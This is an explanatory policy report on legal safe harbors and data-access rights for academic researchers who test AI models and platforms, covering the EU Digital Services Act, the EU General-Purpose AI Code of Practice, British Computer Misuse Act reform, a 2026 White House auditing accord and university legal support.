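Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes beyond a promise not to sue by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to give qualified researchers data for studying risks to society. It would apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission classified the chatbot as one of these services, so AI researchers can use it mainly for data audits and studies of the algorithms that determine what people see.

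*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes how slowly the system developed. Researchers have had a right to publicly accessible data since 2023. The EU adopted the detailed rules for non-public data in July 2025, and the portal for requesting it opened that October.

The right has not guaranteed access. *Puppets or partners?* cites a 2026 evaluation that found platforms were delaying or refusing requests for public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that platforms have justified refusals by arguing that a project did not contribute exclusively to understanding "systemic risks" within the EU. On that reading, a team comparing political content in Germany and Brazil might not qualify. Even researchers who get access may receive data that differs from what ordinary users see.

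Researchers must show that their requests for non-public data are necessary and proportionate, which can be hard when they don't know what data a platform holds. They must also pass independent vetting, disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and explain how they will handle the data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that university data protection officers help oversee the process, so one more office can delay a study. The paper also describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants but need grants to pay for the time and legal support required to apply for the data.

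Regulators have begun to enforce the public-data right. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. It decided that X had broken the law partly by imposing terms of service that forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves, for example by scraping. American courts, by contrast, usually ask whether a researcher broke the terms.

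For testing AI models, the more relevant document is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for running the tests or publishing the findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

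Of the measures adopted so far, this comes closest to the 2024 proposal because it covers both lawsuits and accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the promise doesn't protect a student who tests a model without applying. There appears to be no public data on how many academics have applied, how many the companies have turned away, or what the successful applicants have published.

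### Reform plans in Britain

On December 3, 2025, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering changing the Computer Misuse Act to include a statutory defense for people who "spot and share vulnerabilities," provided they met certain safeguards. The CyberUp Campaign welcomed this as a breakthrough after years of lobbying (*Security Minister*, 2025).

Progress was slow at first. Jarvis told Parliament in February that a review was still under way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The next day, the opposition argued in committee for a law requiring ministers to review within 12 months whether a defense was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May, the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its plans for a National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update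 the Computer Misuse Act* said the test was now whether the bill would deliver a clear and workable defense.

Researchers cannot yet rely on the planned defense, so how they would respond to it is unknown. Its value for AI safety will also depend on the wording. A defense for people who find "vulnerabilities" may, like the Justice Department's policy, leave out tests for bias or bad advice. British supporters of reform have mostly discussed AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software. Computer Weekly quotes one who argues that the current law exposes researchers to criminal risk for such automated, large-scale searches, while hostile attackers face no such obstacle. An academic who wants to test the AI itself needs a defense that covers that testing.

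### Hired auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

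These commitments help people whom the companies hire. An auditor's contract, such as METR's with Anthropic, gives the auditor permission that a student lacks, but nothing in the reported commitments protects someone who tests a product uninvited. The accord could make companies less willing to offer a safe harbor, since they could say that outsiders were already checking their models. It could also help academics indirectly if auditing firms hired them as specialists, though the company being audited might then control what they published.

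The government has arrangements for testing advanced models under an executive order from June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by advocates of AI regulation and American innovation, asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, which the administration had kept confidential. University counsel cannot rely on any protection the framework might offer without seeing it.

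Klyman and colleagues had asked Congress to extend the safe harbor for social media research in a proposed law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to cover generative AI. This would be more useful to researchers who test models without an invitation. They also suggested expanding a Defense Department bug bounty for AI models to cover unsafe behavior as well as security flaws.

### Support from universities

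A university can reduce legal risk without waiting for companies or governments to act. According to *Above the Parapets*, Park and Thomas urge universities to defend academic freedom and not to "obey in advance." Obeying in advance would include dropping a study before anyone has complained about it.

Some universities have given students access to independent legal advice. In 2013 New Jersey officials subpoenaed an MIT student over Tidbit, a program that let website visitors mine bitcoin instead of seeing ads. MIT's president then promised to find students independent legal help, and a technology law clinic at Boston University now serves students at both universities. The clinic represents the students, so it avoids the conflict of interest that researchers complain about with university lawyers.

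A clinic will not necessarily lead to more studies. Its lawyers may find risks that a student had never considered, for example under fraud law, and persuade the student to change the plan. That could be a good result, but it would count as a failure if the clinic were judged only by the number of studies completed. Confidentiality also makes it difficult for clinics to publish records of the projects they advise on.

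Outside universities, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund also helps pay for lawyers when people face legal trouble over good-faith security research. The fund started in 2023 with money from Google. Research on a jailbreak that exposes private data might qualify, but a study of political bias looks less like the security work the fund was set up to support.

Universities could also indemnify researchers, that is, promise to pay their legal costs and any damages. Many already do this for employees acting within their jobs, but doctoral students may not be employees. Covering students would make them less afraid of a lawsuit, but it would also shift the cost to the university and give its lawyers a stronger reason to refuse the study. A university could avoid this by insuring itself against such claims or by sending students to a legal clinic early.
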